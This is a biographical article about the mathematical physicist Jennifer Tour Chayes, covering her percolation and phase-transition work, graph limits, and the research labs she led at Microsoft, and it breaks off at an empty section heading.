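# Jennifer Tour Chayes: her career in mathematical physics, at Microsoft Research and at UC Berkeley

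## Education and research in mathematical physics, to 1997

Jennifer Tour Chayes is an American mathematical physicist and computer scientist who works on phase transitions and large networks. She was a professor of mathematics who proved theorems about magnets and random grids, then spent more than twenty years building research groups at Microsoft. She is now dean of the UC Berkeley College of Computing, Data Science, and Society, and in that role wrote the opening letter of its *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

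### From the laboratory to theory

Chayes entered Wesleyan University, in Connecticut, as a premedical student. She said on the Association for Computing Machinery's podcast, ACM ByteCast (2025), that she then fell in love with physics, a subject most premeds hate. She graduated with majors in biology and physics. She spent a year in a cell biology laboratory, where she traced the growth of tetrahymena, a single-celled organism, using radioactively tagged thymidine, a building block of DNA. In Brody's *Lab of Ideas*, a profile for Wesleyan's magazine, she recalled that her mind wandered when the work was slow, and that her adviser caught her drawing the radioactive liquid up a pipette by mouth. She took this as a sign that she should do theory.

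Sources disagree on the year of her degree. Brody's article in Wesleyan Magazine gives her class as 1979, but a later article there, *Microsoft Data Scientist Jennifer Chayes ’78 Elected to National Academy of Sciences*, gives it as 1978. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Jennifer Chayes* page lists a B.A. in 1979, which is probably better evidence because it dates the degree itself. She told Brody that she took Fortran in 1975, as a freshman, which fits either class. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical sketch, she graduated first in her class.

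She wanted to do mathematical physics, which was less fashionable than theoretical physics and required proofs where theoretical physicists often accept a convincing calculation. In a 2017 interview with the mathematician Anthony Bonato, published in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society (2022), she said people had told her it would not get her a job. The summer before her senior year she met Barry Simon, a mathematical physicist at Princeton, who tried to steer her toward other graduate schools because Princeton took only one or two students a year in the field. She left depressed. She later learned that Simon sat on the admissions committee and had pushed to get her in.

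At Princeton she at first expected to become a particle physicist. Then she took Elliott Lieb's class on atomic physics, liked the class better than the subject, and asked him to supervise her in statistical physics, the study of how large numbers of particles behave together. Michael Aizenman became her second adviser. She told Bonato that her work with Lieb was more analytical and her work with Aizenman more probabilistic.

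### Phase transitions and percolation

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's overall behavior as one quantity passes a critical value. For example, water stops flowing when its temperature drops just below the freezing point, though its individual molecules stay the same.

Percolation is one of the simplest models that has such a transition. In an infinite grid of points, each link between neighbors is open with probability p and closed otherwise, independently of the other links. Chayes explains the idea with coffee. Each passage between the grains either lets liquid through or does not, and although no two cups have the same arrangement of grains, one espresso is much like another. When p is small, the open links form isolated clusters. Once p passes a threshold, p_c, there is an infinite cluster of connected open links. On the two-dimensional square grid, p_c is exactly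 1/2, so every cluster is finite at p = 0.49 and an infinite one exists at p = 0.51.

The correlation length, ξ, measures how far connections extend. Below the threshold, the chance that two points a distance r apart share a cluster falls off roughly as e^(−r/ξ). As p approaches p_c, ξ grows without limit, and physicists expect it to grow as a power, |p − p_c|^(−ν). The exponent ν (nu) should depend on the dimension of the grid and hardly at all on its details.

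All of this applies to an infinite grid. In a finite box, the probability of any event is a polynomial in p, so it changes smoothly. The transition is spread over a range of p around p_c, called the scaling window, which narrows as the box grows.

### The 1983 thesis

Her doctoral thesis, *The Inverse Problem, Plaquette Percolation and a Generalized Potts Model*, treats three separate problems. Physicists usually start from the forces on a collection of particles and work out how densely the particles gather in each place. The inverse problem is to start from the density and find which forces produced it, and whether more than one set could have. Chayes proved that a solution exists and is unique in essentially all classical systems without "hard cores", meaning particles that cannot overlap. She also proved that the solution varies continuously with the density, so a small enough change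 in the density changes the forces only slightly. *The inverse problem in classical statistical mechanics* (Chayes, Chayes and Lieb, 1984), the journal version, runs to 65 pages. Its second author, Lincoln Chayes, was a fellow student who co-wrote much of her work in these years.

The second problem is a version of percolation with surfaces in place of paths. A plaquette is a unit square of a lattice, and each one is present or absent at random. The problem is to find the probability that the plaquettes present form a surface whose edge is a given closed loop. This probability shrinks exponentially with the area the loop encloses when plaquettes are scarce, but only with the loop's length when they are plentiful, which is far slower for a large loop. Chayes proved that the system passes from the area law to the length law in every dimension from three upward.

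The third part connects this to magnets. In an s-state Potts model, each site of a lattice takes one of s values, and neighboring sites tend to have the same value. Fortuin and Kasteleyn had found that this model is equivalent to percolation with each configuration weighted by an extra factor of s raised to the number of clusters. In the limit s = 1, this factor disappears, leaving ordinary percolation. Chayes constructed a Potts model that yields plaquette percolation in the same limit. She told Bonato that her graduate work on random surfaces and percolation helped set the "lenses" through which she has looked at problems since.

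### The 1986 bound

According to the Institute for Advanced Study, Jennifer Chayes held postdoctoral posts at Harvard from 1983 to 1985 and at Cornell from 1985 to 1987. In both places she studied disordered materials, in which impurities make the interactions vary at random from place to place. At Harvard she belonged to both the mathematics and physics departments. During her time there, Chayes, Chayes and Fröhlich (1985) worked out in *The Low-Temperature Behavior of Disordered Magnets* how dense the magnetic couplings must be for a diluted magnet to stay ordered at low temperature.

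The result from this period that physicists know by its authors' initials, the CCFS bound, came a year later. Jennifer and Lincoln Chayes, Daniel Fisher and Thomas Spencer published it in *Finite-size scaling and correlation lengths for disordered systems* (1986). For a large class of disordered systems in d dimensions, they proved that

ν ≥ 2/d.

A rough argument explains the 2/d. A block of side L contains on the order of L^d links, so chance will make its actual density of open links differ from p by about L^(−d/2), just as the share of heads in N coin tosses differs from one half by about 1/√N. If the densities of blocks as large as the correlation length ξ fluctuated by more than |p − p_c|, many of these blocks would lie on the wrong side of the threshold, and the system's phase could hardly be clear at that scale. So ξ^(−d/2) can be no larger than |p − p_c|, up to a constant. Substituting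 |p − p_c|^(−ν) for ξ gives |p − p_c|^(νd/2) ≤ |p − p_c|, again up to a constant. Because |p − p_c| is less than one, νd/2 must be at least 1, so ν ≥ 2/d.

In three dimensions the bound is ν ≥ 2/3. If the density is 0.001 away from the threshold, a block of side 100 holds on the order of a million links, so its density fluctuates by about 0.001, the same as the distance to the threshold. The correlation length must then be at least about 100 grid spacings, up to a constant factor. At a distance of one millionth, it must be at least about 10,000. Simulations of three-dimensional percolation put ν near 0.88, which satisfies the bound. The Ising magnet, a model in which each spin points up or down and neighbors tend to align, has ν of about 0.63 in three dimensions when it is uniform. This value can be below 2/3 because a uniform magnet has no disorder. Adding random impurities must change the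 exponent if the transition stays continuous.

A. B. Harris had come close to this result in 1974 by arguing that weak disorder does not change a transition's critical behavior if the uniform system has ν above 2/d. Unlike Harris's criterion, the 1986 bound does not require a uniform system, so it applies to cases such as disordered electronic systems that have no uniform counterpart.

The proof is more careful than the block argument. *Correlation Length Bounds for Disordered Ising Ferromagnets* (Chayes, Chayes and colleagues, 1989) restates it in a form that is easy to follow. The proof uses a yes-or-no event that marks criticality for each size L. In percolation, the event could be that an open path crosses a box of thickness L. The event's probability must be at least some constant c at every size at the threshold, and must fall to zero as L grows below the threshold. The finite-size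 correlation length, ξ_f, is the largest L at which the probability is at least c/2.

The key step is to show that the probability of an event depending on N independent random variables changes with p at a rate of at most a constant times √N. Intuitively, changing p by δ shifts the expected number of open links by Nδ, while chance alone moves that number by about √N, so the effect of a change much smaller than 1/√N is small compared with the random variation. In a box slightly larger than ξ_f, the probability drops from at least c at the threshold to below c/2 at p. Since N is of order L^d, a drop of that size requires L^(d/2) × |p − p_c| to exceed some constant. It follows, regardless of what the system is made of, that ξ_f is at least a constant times |p − p_c|^(−2/d).

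The theorem, however, applies to ξ_f, a length that depends on the chosen event. Extending the bound to a system's own correlation length requires a further proof that the two lengths grow together. By 1989 that proof existed in full only for percolation, and Chayes and her three co-authors wrote the 1989 paper mainly to supply it for disordered Ising magnets. In *Revisiting the Theory of Finite Size Scaling in Disordered Systems*, Pázmándi, Scalettar and Zimányi (1997) argued that in other systems the two lengths can grow differently. On their account, the standard averaging over samples adds noise with its own length scale, whose exponent is exactly 2/d, while the system's intrinsic exponent ν can be smaller. They gave two exactly solved examples.

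This does not invalidate the theorem or affect its application to percolation and the Ising magnets, where the link between the two lengths has been proved. It matters more for Anderson localization, in which disorder traps electrons. Chayes and her coauthors wrote in 1986 that their bound put stringent constraints on theories and experiments there, but they had to assume that a suitable correlation length could be defined.

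### UCLA and the Institute for Advanced Study

Chayes told ACM ByteCast that three and a half years after her doctorate, she and Lincoln Chayes had seven joint offers of tenured posts in mathematics and physics departments. They chose mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles, where she became a tenured professor in 1987, at the age of 30. She tried to build ties with the physics department, but recalled that this was difficult because UCLA had no joint appointments and the National Science Foundation was uncomfortable with interdisciplinary work. In the 2026 Science Friday interview *For Jennifer Chayes, math is a ‘native tongue’*, she said that people had been telling her since her doctorate to choose between mathematics and physics. These are her own accounts, given decades later.

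She spent two periods at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, in 1994–95 and 1996–97, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Jennifer Tour Chayes* page. Brody writes that while on leave there, she set up a program that brought computer scientists, mathematicians and physicists together on phase transitions and on constraint satisfaction problems, which require choosing values for many variables so that every condition in a set holds. She left for Microsoft in 1997 after its chief technology officer, Nathan Myhrvold, recruited her.

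### The 1998 lecture

A year later Chayes gave an invited lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berlin. *Finite-Size Scaling in Percolation* (Chayes 1998), the written version, is the best short summary of this line of work. It presents results she obtained with the mathematicians Harry Kesten and Joel Spencer and with her husband, Christian Borgs, who later co-founded her Microsoft groups. They wanted to know how a sharp transition emerges from large but finite systems, and how wide the scaling window is.

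They modeled their work on a known result about random graphs. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi had studied N points in which every pair is linked with the same probability, c/N, so the graph has no geometry. The largest cluster has a size of order log N when c is below 1, N^(2/3) when c equals 1, and N when c is above 1. Later work found that the behavior at c = 1 persists throughout a window in which the link probability is within about 1/N^(4/3) of 1/N.

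For percolation in a d-dimensional box of side n, Chayes and her co-authors found the window to be

p_c ± c/n^(1/ν),

where c is now just a constant. A system looks critical at any scale shorter than its correlation length, so the window ends where the correlation length has shrunk to the size of the box. Setting n equal to |p − p_c|^(−ν) and solving for p gives the formula. The 1986 bound then has a direct meaning. Because ν is at least 2/d, the window can never be narrower than about n^(−d/2), the amount by which the density of the whole box fluctuates by chance.

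The largest clusters behave differently below, inside and above the window. In the table, d_f is the fractal dimension of the large critical clusters, which is smaller than d, and P∞ is the fraction of points in the infinite cluster.

| Position | Largest cluster, random graph of N points | Largest cluster, box of side n |
|---|---|---|
| Below the window | log N (c fixed below 1) | ξ^(d_f) × log(n/ξ) |
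| Inside the window | N^(2/3) | n^(d_f) |
| Above the window | N (c fixed above 1) | n^d × P∞ |

Above the window, one cluster is much larger than the rest. Inside it, many clusters are of the largest scale, and smaller clusters sit in the holes of larger ones. This bears on an old puzzle about what physicists call the incipient infinite cluster, which seems about to become infinite at p_c. People who run simulations had always taken it to be the largest cluster in the box. Chayes and her co-authors justified that practice, with the proviso that there is no single such cluster inside the window.

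The results depend on seven assumptions about how critical percolation scales. The four proved all seven in two dimensions, using constructions that Chayes described as among the most complicated anyone had made for two-dimensional percolation. They expected the assumptions to hold up to about six dimensions. The power-law forms given here also assume that the critical exponents exist, which mathematicians had not yet proved in low dimensions.

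Chayes ended by comparing the results with the random graph, though she noted that the theorems do not strictly apply to it. Written in terms of the volume N = n^d, with the exponents that hold when geometry plays no role, the lattice formula gives a window of 1/N ± c/N^(4/3), inside which the largest cluster has size N^(2/3). Combinatorialists had already found these values by detailed counting.

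## The Theory Group at Microsoft Research, 1997 to 2008

Nathan Myhrvold had studied physics with Chayes at Princeton, in a graduate class that she told Microsoft had only 20 people. In 1996, according to the 2007 Scientific American article *Graph Theory and Teatime*, he suggested that she and Borgs come to Microsoft. She asked him if he was crazy, since nobody could make money from what she and Borgs did. She had tenure at UCLA, and Borgs held a chair in statistical physics at Leipzig. Her only training in computer science was one freshman class in Fortran and Pascal. She told Brody that she did not know how to program or own a Windows machine.

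She visited Redmond anyway, and her hosts kept asking what it would take to bring her there. She told ACM ByteCast that she had probably been supposed to ask for stock options, but as a University of California professor she did not know that. She asked instead for six researchers (who could be very senior), six postdocs, and six places for visitors on sabbatical, in any subject she liked. By her account, the answer was "Sold." She planned to call it the Math, Physics, and Theoretical Computer Science Group, but Myhrvold told her to just call it the Theory Group.

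### Why Microsoft paid for theory

Myhrvold told Brody that Microsoft needed mathematicians for theoretical work, and that Chayes's skills in mathematics and physics were very relevant to developing advanced algorithms. Myhrvold also said that Microsoft Research set out to refute Silicon Valley's view that companies should not do long-range research. Silicon Valley had drawn that lesson from Xerox, whose Palo Alto Research Center had invented much of modern computing, including the graphical user interface, but which had then let Apple and Microsoft profit from it.

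Chayes remembers him being more candid about the odds. She told the Microsoft Research Podcast (2018) that he described research as a portfolio and her group as "my junk bonds", meaning high-risk investments that might pay off well. When she first met Bill Gates, she congratulated him on hiring a group that would not pay off for a hundred years. Gates replied that there were not enough of them to worry about. In the podcast, she said this meeting took place two months after she arrived, but she told Brody it was six months.

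It is unclear how soon the group's work benefited Microsoft. Scientific American judged in 2007 that the group was probably the Microsoft department least relevant to product development. Myhrvold told Brody that it had important insights into products from very early on, and cited search algorithms, though he was defending his own hiring decision. Henry Cohn, a mathematician who worked for Chayes and Borgs in Redmond, told Brody that they never gave anyone a question from a product group to work on.

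### The first hires

Chayes told ACM ByteCast that her first hire was a young researcher from Bell Labs who had just won a major award in combinatorics. The second was Michael Freedman, a topologist with a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Microsoft (1997) announced his appointment on July 3 of that year and described the Theory Group as newly formed. The third was László Lovász, a leading figure in discrete mathematics, who won the Wolf Prize a couple of weeks after Microsoft hired him.

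By 2007, according to Scientific American, the group had nine full-time researchers, eight postdocs, five academics on sabbatical and 150 to 200 shorter-term visitors a year. This was only slightly more than Chayes had asked for. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had worked at Bell Labs, told the magazine that a university would find it very hard, if not impossible, to build such a group in ten years, and that Microsoft's resources played a role.

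The group's members worked on very different problems. Freedman studied how topology could protect a quantum computer from errors, and later left to form his own group within Microsoft. Oded Schramm proved results about random two-dimensional shapes whose statistics stay the same under certain distortions. Cohn studied how densely spheres can be packed in 8 and 24 dimensions. Chayes and Borgs mostly continued to study phase transitions, but now in problems from computer science.

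### Random 2-SAT

A 2-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m conditions called clauses. Each clause concerns two variables, such as "x is true or y is false". The task is to choose values that make every clause hold, so 2-SAT is a constraint satisfaction problem. This can be impossible even with two variables. The clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" together rule out all four combinations of values.

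In the random version, the m clauses are chosen uniformly at random from all possible clauses. When n is large, almost every formula with less than one clause per variable has a solution, and almost none with more than one does. Goerdt, Chvátal and Reed, and Fernandez de la Vega had established this threshold in the 1990s.

Counting implications shows roughly why the threshold is 1. The clause "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true, and if y is false, x must be true. So m clauses give 2m implications. There are 2n literals, meaning variables and their negations, so making one literal true forces m/n others on average. If this number is below 1, chains of forced values soon end. If it is above 1, some chains run through a large part of the formula, and eventually a variable is forced to be both true and false.

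In *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition* (1999), Béla Bollobás, Borgs, Chayes, Jeong Han Kim and David Wilson found how sharp the transition is for finite n. They proved that the scaling window is

m/n = 1 ± (a constant) × n^(−1/3).

Leaving the constants aside, a formula with a thousand variables is in the window when m/n is within 0.1 of the threshold, or between about 900 and 1,100 clauses. With a million variables, m/n must be within 0.01 of the threshold, or between about 990,000 and 1,010,000 clauses. The window for m/n is ten times narrower, although it spans a hundred times as many clauses.

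The proof tracks a set of literals that the five called the spine. A literal is in the spine if some satisfiable part of the formula forces it to be false. Adding the clause "x or y" to a satisfiable formula makes it unsatisfiable exactly when both x and y are in the spine. At the threshold, the spine contains about n^(2/3) of the 2n literals, so a random new clause has a chance of order (n^(−1/3))², or n^(−2/3), of having both its literals in the spine. Producing a contradiction therefore takes on the order of n^(2/3) more clauses. Dividing by n gives n^(−1/3), the width of the window.

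The largest cluster in a critical random graph also has size n^(2/3), and Bollobás and colleagues showed that the two problems have the same critical exponents. Their approach is close to the one Borgs and Chayes had used for percolation with Kesten and Spencer, in which they controlled the growth of a quantity that is negligible on one side of the transition and large on the other.

The window is asymmetric. For a random formula with n variables and m = (1 + ε)n clauses, the chance of having no solution is of order 1/(n|ε|³) below the window, while the chance of having a solution is exponentially small in nε³ above it. With a million variables and ε = ±0.1, n|ε|³ is 1,000. Constants aside, roughly one formula in a thousand has no solution at 900,000 clauses, while the chance of a solution at 1,100,000 clauses is on the scale of e^(−1000).

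It was the first complete and rigorous analysis of this kind for a satisfiability problem. Earlier simulations had suggested an exponent of 1/2.8 instead of 1/3, apparently because they used formulas that were too short.

A computer can decide any 2-SAT formula in time proportional to its length, whether the formula is below, at or above the threshold. The sharp change is in whether solutions exist. With three literals in each clause, the problem becomes 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for thousands of other problems. Experiments had suggested that the hardest random instances of 3-SAT cluster near its transition, which is partly why computer scientists became interested in phase transitions. But the 2-SAT result shows that a problem can have a sharp transition without being hard to solve.

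### Splitting numbers into two equal sums

The next problem, which is NP-complete, is to divide a list of whole numbers into two sets whose sums are as close as possible. A split is perfect if the sums are equal or, when the total is odd, differ by one. In *Phase Transition and Finite-Size Scaling for the Integer Partitioning Problem*, Borgs, Chayes and Pittel (2001) studied n random whole numbers between 1 and 2^m, so that each has about m binary digits. They proved that for large n there are almost certainly many perfect splits if m/n is below 1, and almost certainly none if it is above 1.

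The threshold comes from a count. There are 2^n ways to assign the numbers to the two sets, and the difference between the sums is typically of order 2^m × √n. The expected number of assignments with a difference of zero is therefore about 2^n / (2^m × √n), which is large when m is well below n and tiny when m is well above it. Mertens (2003), in *The Easiest Hard Problem*, gives a version with the constants filled in. For 100 numbers it gives the following:

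| Digits per number (m) | m/n | Expected number of perfect splits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | about 2^47, or more than 100 trillion |
| 150 | 1.5 | about 2^(−53), or less than one in a quadrillion |

If the expected number of perfect splits is small, there are almost certainly none, but a large expected number does not make it almost certain that one exists, because a few unusual sets of numbers could account for nearly all of them. Borgs and colleagues therefore wrote the number of perfect splits as an integral and estimated how much it varies from one random set of numbers to another. Below the window, the number of perfect splits stays close to its expected value.

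The scaling window has a width of order 1/n, much narrower than in 2-SAT. Its center is slightly below 1, at 1 − (log₂ n)/(2n), which is about 0.967 for 100 numbers. At n = 100, their limiting formula gives the chance of a perfect split as about 99% with 94 digits, 55% with 97 and 10% with 100. Gent and Walsh, who introduced the ratio m/n, had earlier estimated from simulations that the threshold was 0.96. The shift below 1 explains their error, which Mertens attributes to the small size of the systems they could simulate.

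Mertens had also found the transition earlier, using a physics argument that Borgs and colleagues called compelling but not rigorous. They proved the transition and described the window in detail. As far as they knew, this was the first rigorous analysis of finite-size scaling in an NP-complete problem.

Difficulty is more closely tied to the transition here than in 2-SAT. Mertens ran two exact search methods on random 20-digit binary numbers. The work grew exponentially until there were about 22 numbers, where the transition falls, and then decreased, because a search can stop once it finds a perfect split.

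But perfect splits can be hard to find even when there are many of them. With 100 numbers of 50 digits, only about one split in 2^53 is perfect. The best fast method Mertens considered repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. His estimate implies that for 100 numbers, this method usually finds a perfect split only up to about 22 digits, even though perfect splits almost certainly exist up to roughly 97 digits.

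Chayes explained the practical side to Scientific American using the example of two processors sharing a workload. Past the transition, she said, a programmer cannot improve a nearly balanced division by moving a few tasks across, and "may as well start over." Two years before that article, in *Proof of the local REM conjecture for number partitioning I* (2005), she, Borgs, Mertens and Chandra Nair had proved that two splits with almost the same difference between their sums are typically as unlike each other as two splits chosen at random. This supports her point, because finding a good split gives almost no help in finding a slightly better one. The result describes how the solutions are arranged and does not prove that every algorithm must be slow.

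### Models of the internet and the web

Chayes's move into networks started with a remark from her manager, Dan Ling. He had heard the computer scientist John Hopcroft talk about modeling the internet as a random network, and told her it sounded like what she did. She read the talk and agreed. She told the Microsoft Research Podcast that she and Borgs invited Hopcroft to visit and began working with him on models of the internet and the web, and on algorithms to combat web spam.

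The web resembles percolation in that nobody designs the whole network. Each page's author decides what to link to, much as each passage in a porous rock is open or closed, and the question is what structure results. But the random graphs of Erdős and Rényi model the web poorly. Nearly every node in them has close to the average number of links, whereas a few web pages have enormous numbers of links. Web pages that link to the same page are also unusually likely to link to each other.

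The clearest application was to web spam. Scientific American reported that Chayes and Borgs had shown that the links leading out from spam sites form different patterns from those around normal sites, and that Microsoft's developers were building this finding into search engines. The report is the best independent evidence for Myhrvold's claim about search, although it gave no figures for how well the method worked.

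### Graph limits

The work on the internet also led Chayes to the more abstract question of what the limit of a growing network would be. She had in mind the continuous limit that physicists often use in place of a huge number of particles, as when they describe a gas by its density. Chayes told ACM ByteCast that Lovász replied "What are you talking about?" when she and Borgs asked him.

Lovász also says that she asked the question. Nešetřil (2014), in a review of Lovász's book *Large networks and graph limits*, quotes him as saying that three colleagues in the Theory Group each asked him a question within a couple of months in 2003. Freedman asked which graph properties can be written as a certain kind of sum from statistical physics. Chayes asked whether sequences of graphs have a limit. Vera Sós, a visitor from Budapest, asked about graphs that have several types of node and look random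 but are not. The three questions turned out to be closely related.

Defining convergence for a sequence of graphs requires a way to judge how similar two large graphs are, and the group used subgraph densities. The edge density of a graph is the chance that two randomly chosen nodes are linked, and the triangle density is the chance that three randomly chosen nodes are all linked to one another. Every small pattern has a density of this kind. A sequence of graphs converges if the density of every pattern approaches a limit.

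The limit itself is a graphon, a function W(x, y) on the unit square with values between 0 and 1 and with W(x, y) = W(y, x). One can think of x and y as the types of two nodes and of W(x, y) as the probability that nodes of those types are linked. To generate a network from a graphon, give each node a random number between 0 and 1 as its type, and then link each pair with the probability that W assigns to it. The triangle density is the average of

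W(x, y) × W(y, z) × W(x, z)

over all x, y and z, and other patterns work in the same way.

For example, consider a network of two equal groups in which two nodes are linked with probability 0.8 if they belong to the same group and 0.2 if they do not. Its graphon is a square cut into four equal blocks, with 0.8 in the two blocks on the diagonal and 0.2 in the other two. Two random nodes are in the same group half the time, so the edge density is

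½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5.

Three random nodes are all in one group a quarter of the time, and then they form a triangle with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Otherwise two are in one group and one is in the other, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. The triangle density is therefore

¼ × 0.512 + ¾ × 0.032 = 0.152.

A uniform network with the same edge density has a triangle density of 0.5³ = 0.125. With 1,000 nodes, it would have about 21 million triangles, compared with about 25 million in the other network. The triangle count therefore distinguishes two networks that have about the same number of links.

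### Who founded the field

Lovász and Szegedy proved in *Limits of dense graph sequences* (2004) that every convergent sequence of dense graphs has a graphon as its limit, and that every graphon is the limit of some sequence. Chayes was not an author of that paper, so credit for the limit object belongs to Lovász and Szegedy.

Her main contribution was to the theory of convergence, with Borgs, Lovász, Sós and Katalin Vesztergombi. In *Convergent Sequences of Dense Graphs I*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2006) credit Itai Benjamini and Oded Schramm with an earlier notion of convergence for graphs whose nodes have a bounded number of links, and themselves with the one for dense graphs. They also defined a distance between graphs based on the number of links between sets of nodes. They compared sets rather than individual pairs because two random graphs with edge density one half disagree on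 about half of all pairs, yet are indistinguishable for most purposes. To calculate the distance, they lined up the two graphs as well as possible, found the two sets for which the counts differ most, and divided that difference by the square of the number of nodes. They proved that a sequence converges in this distance exactly when all its subgraph densities converge.

This equivalence matters because subgraph densities, which anyone can estimate by sampling a few nodes at a time, also determine a graph's large-scale structure.

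ACM ByteCast introduced Chayes as one of the inventors of the field of graphons. In Bonato's *Interview with a mathematician*, she said that "we invented" graph limits and named the same five people, leaving out Balázs Szegedy. Other mathematicians divide the credit differently. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) says that Lovász founded the subject with co-authors and students, and *An introduction to large deviations for random graphs* (2016) also credits him most prominently. The survey *Analytic representations of large graphs* attributes the foundations to papers by all six. Lovász told the European Mathematical Society that several people started the work at Microsoft, and listed Chayes and Borgs along with Vesztergombi, Szegedy, Sós and Lex Schrijver.

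It is fair to call Chayes one of about half a dozen co-founders of the theory of dense graph limits, but wrong to call her the inventor of graphons.

### What graphons were used for

Mathematicians came to use graphons to prove which combinations of subgraph densities are possible, and to study very unlikely events in random graphs, such as having far more triangles than expected.

The use of graphons in statistics surprised Chayes. She told the podcast that she and Borgs spent about ten years in "Mathland" before a researcher at a machine learning conference told her that he was using her graphons to model networks. A graphon can describe a large network without a separate parameter for every pair of nodes, which reduces the risk of fitting noise. *Graphons* (Borgs and Chayes, 2017) reviews theorems showing that, for a wide variety of models, one can recover the graphon behind a network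 more and more accurately as the network grows. It presents graphons as a way to describe networks such as Facebook and LinkedIn. By Chayes's own account, people at many companies use the framework.

The original theory did not answer her question about the internet, because it works for dense graphs, in which each node is linked to a substantial fraction of the others. Real networks are usually sparse. A network of a million nodes with ten links each has an edge density of about 0.00001, and if the number of links per node stays at ten as the network grows, the density goes to zero. Every such sequence has the same limit, a graphon that is zero everywhere. As Chayes put it to Bonato, Facebook keeps growing, but she is not friends with a fixed fraction of its users. She and Borgs later developed two theories for sparse graphs, doing most of this work after they left Redmond in 2008 to open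 a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

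## The New England, New York City and Montreal labs, 2008 to 2019

Chayes and Borgs proposed the Cambridge laboratory to Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive. Chayes had become interested in the economics of online services, and she told ACM ByteCast that some of the best economists were at MIT, Harvard and the National Bureau of Economic Research, all in Cambridge. She argued to Ballmer that Microsoft should study how its services would make money while it was still developing them, because "you can't just slap the business model on at the end". By her account, he told her to go for it.

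### New England

Microsoft announced the New England lab in February 2008, with Chayes as managing director and Borgs as her deputy (Microsoft, 2008). It was the company's sixth research lab and its first on the East Coast, and Chayes was the first woman to head one. The lab opened in July, and at the official opening in September Microsoft named them as the lab's founders.

Under the original plan, social scientists would work out what people wanted to do online, theorists would devise algorithms to make it possible, and a small design group would make the results pleasant to use. Chayes, Borgs, Henry Cohn and the computer scientist Butler Lampson already worked for Microsoft Research. Chayes said in *Innovation Inquiries*, a Microsoft Research interview from the lab's first months, that she had since hired two permanent researchers and seven postdocs, and that the lab had already run out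 of space.

Her most unusual hire was danah boyd, an anthropologist who studied how people behave on social networking sites. Boyd told Brody that she was finishing her doctorate at Berkeley when she met Chayes at a dinner party, and that she had loathed Boston until then. She and Chayes worked on a system for recommending things to users of social networks. Chayes said she could devise plenty of algorithms but did not know which ones people would want. Boyd contributed her understanding of what people were trying to achieve online. In 2010 the two were filing a patent with others.

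Boyd founded the lab's Social Media Collective, a group of researchers who mostly used interviews and observation. Microsoft Research later hired Nancy Baym, Kate Crawford and Mary Gray, who used similar methods. Chayes recalled that people at Microsoft were puzzled and asked her why she was hiring them. She told the Microsoft Research Podcast that she did so because qualitative researchers help to find the right questions to ask.

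The economists' work had a more obvious connection to Microsoft's business. Susan Athey, a Harvard economist who had worked on the design of government auctions, studied how search engines sell advertising. When someone searches for running shoes, the search engine auctions the advertising positions on the results page, and advertisers pay only for clicks. In a simple version, the highest bidder gets the top position and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next position and pays the third-highest bid, and so on.

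Suppose three advertisers bid $4, $3 and $1 for two positions, which get 100 and 80 clicks. If a click is worth $4 to the highest bidder, the top position earns it 100 × ($4 − $3) = $100. If it cut its bid to $2, it would fall to the second position, pay $1 a click and earn 80 × ($4 − $1) = $240. The search engine's income would drop from $380 to $280. An engineer who tested an auction only on past bids would miss this, because advertisers change their bids when the rules change. Athey told Brody that her research helped explain how to design and operate these auctions, and that search advertising was an important and growing business for Microsoft.

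Chayes said that Athey was also Microsoft's chief economist at the time and that they founded the first group to combine microeconomics with machine learning.

### New York City

The New York lab opened on May 3, 2012, a month after Yahoo announced it was cutting 2,000 jobs, which GeekWire put at 14 percent of its workforce. Chayes wrote in *Start Spreading the News … Announcing Microsoft Research New York City!* that the lab would start with 15 researchers, most from Yahoo's research division. According to Xconomy's *Microsoft Adds NYC Research Site Targeting Social Science Questions*, only eight were confirmed at that point.

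The three most prominent were David Pennock, who worked on prediction markets and other problems spanning economics and computer science; Duncan Watts, a sociologist known for his work on networks; and John Langford, a machine learning researcher. In a review of the lab's first year, Chayes listed five of the 15 under economics, five under computational and behavioral social science, three under machine learning and two under information retrieval. Computational social science uses online experiments and large records of online behavior to study how people act. The New York researchers were therefore more quantitative than boyd's group, but in *Microsoft Research opens New York City lab* (2012) the Social Media Collective welcomed them as people who saw the value of working with ethnographers.

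Chayes became managing director of both labs, and Pennock ran the New York lab day to day as assistant managing director. Pennock told Knies, in *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*, that he, Watts, Langford, Chayes and Borgs would run it together "in a consensus style". He also said the chance to work for Chayes had convinced him to join. She can fairly be called a co-founder of the lab, since she recruited its researchers and led it from the start, though much of the team came as a group from Yahoo.

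An early project was a forecast of the 2012 presidential election. David Rothschild, an economist at the lab, worked with Microsoft's Xbox Live service on polls that drew millions of responses, and built a prediction engine with Pennock and Miro Dudik. Chayes reported that on election night the engine correctly called every state except Florida, though most states were never in doubt.

### Montreal

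The Montreal lab began as Maluuba, a local start-up founded by Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman. It used deep learning to build systems that could read text and answer questions about it. Microsoft (2017) announced that January that it was buying the company, and it completed the purchase within weeks. About eight months later, Chayes told Bonato that Maluuba had been roughly half research and half development, and that she "just got" the lab as an additional responsibility.

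Microsoft Research's biography of Chayes credits her with co-founding all three labs. She described the Montreal lab more accurately to ACM ByteCast, saying that Microsoft had acquired a company and she got to turn it into a research lab. In January 2018, Microsoft hired Geoffrey Gordon, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, as the lab's research director and said it hoped to double the lab's size within two years, to as many as 75 technical experts (Microsoft, 2018).

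Chayes became a Technical Fellow at about the same time as she took on the Montreal lab. A Microsoft blog still listed her as a Distinguished Scientist in April 2017, and Bonato congratulated her on the new rank that year. She told him that the rank was equivalent to corporate vice president but much more technical, and that Microsoft had fewer than thirty Technical Fellows among more than 100,000 employees. She also had a small group in Israel.

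### How she ran the labs

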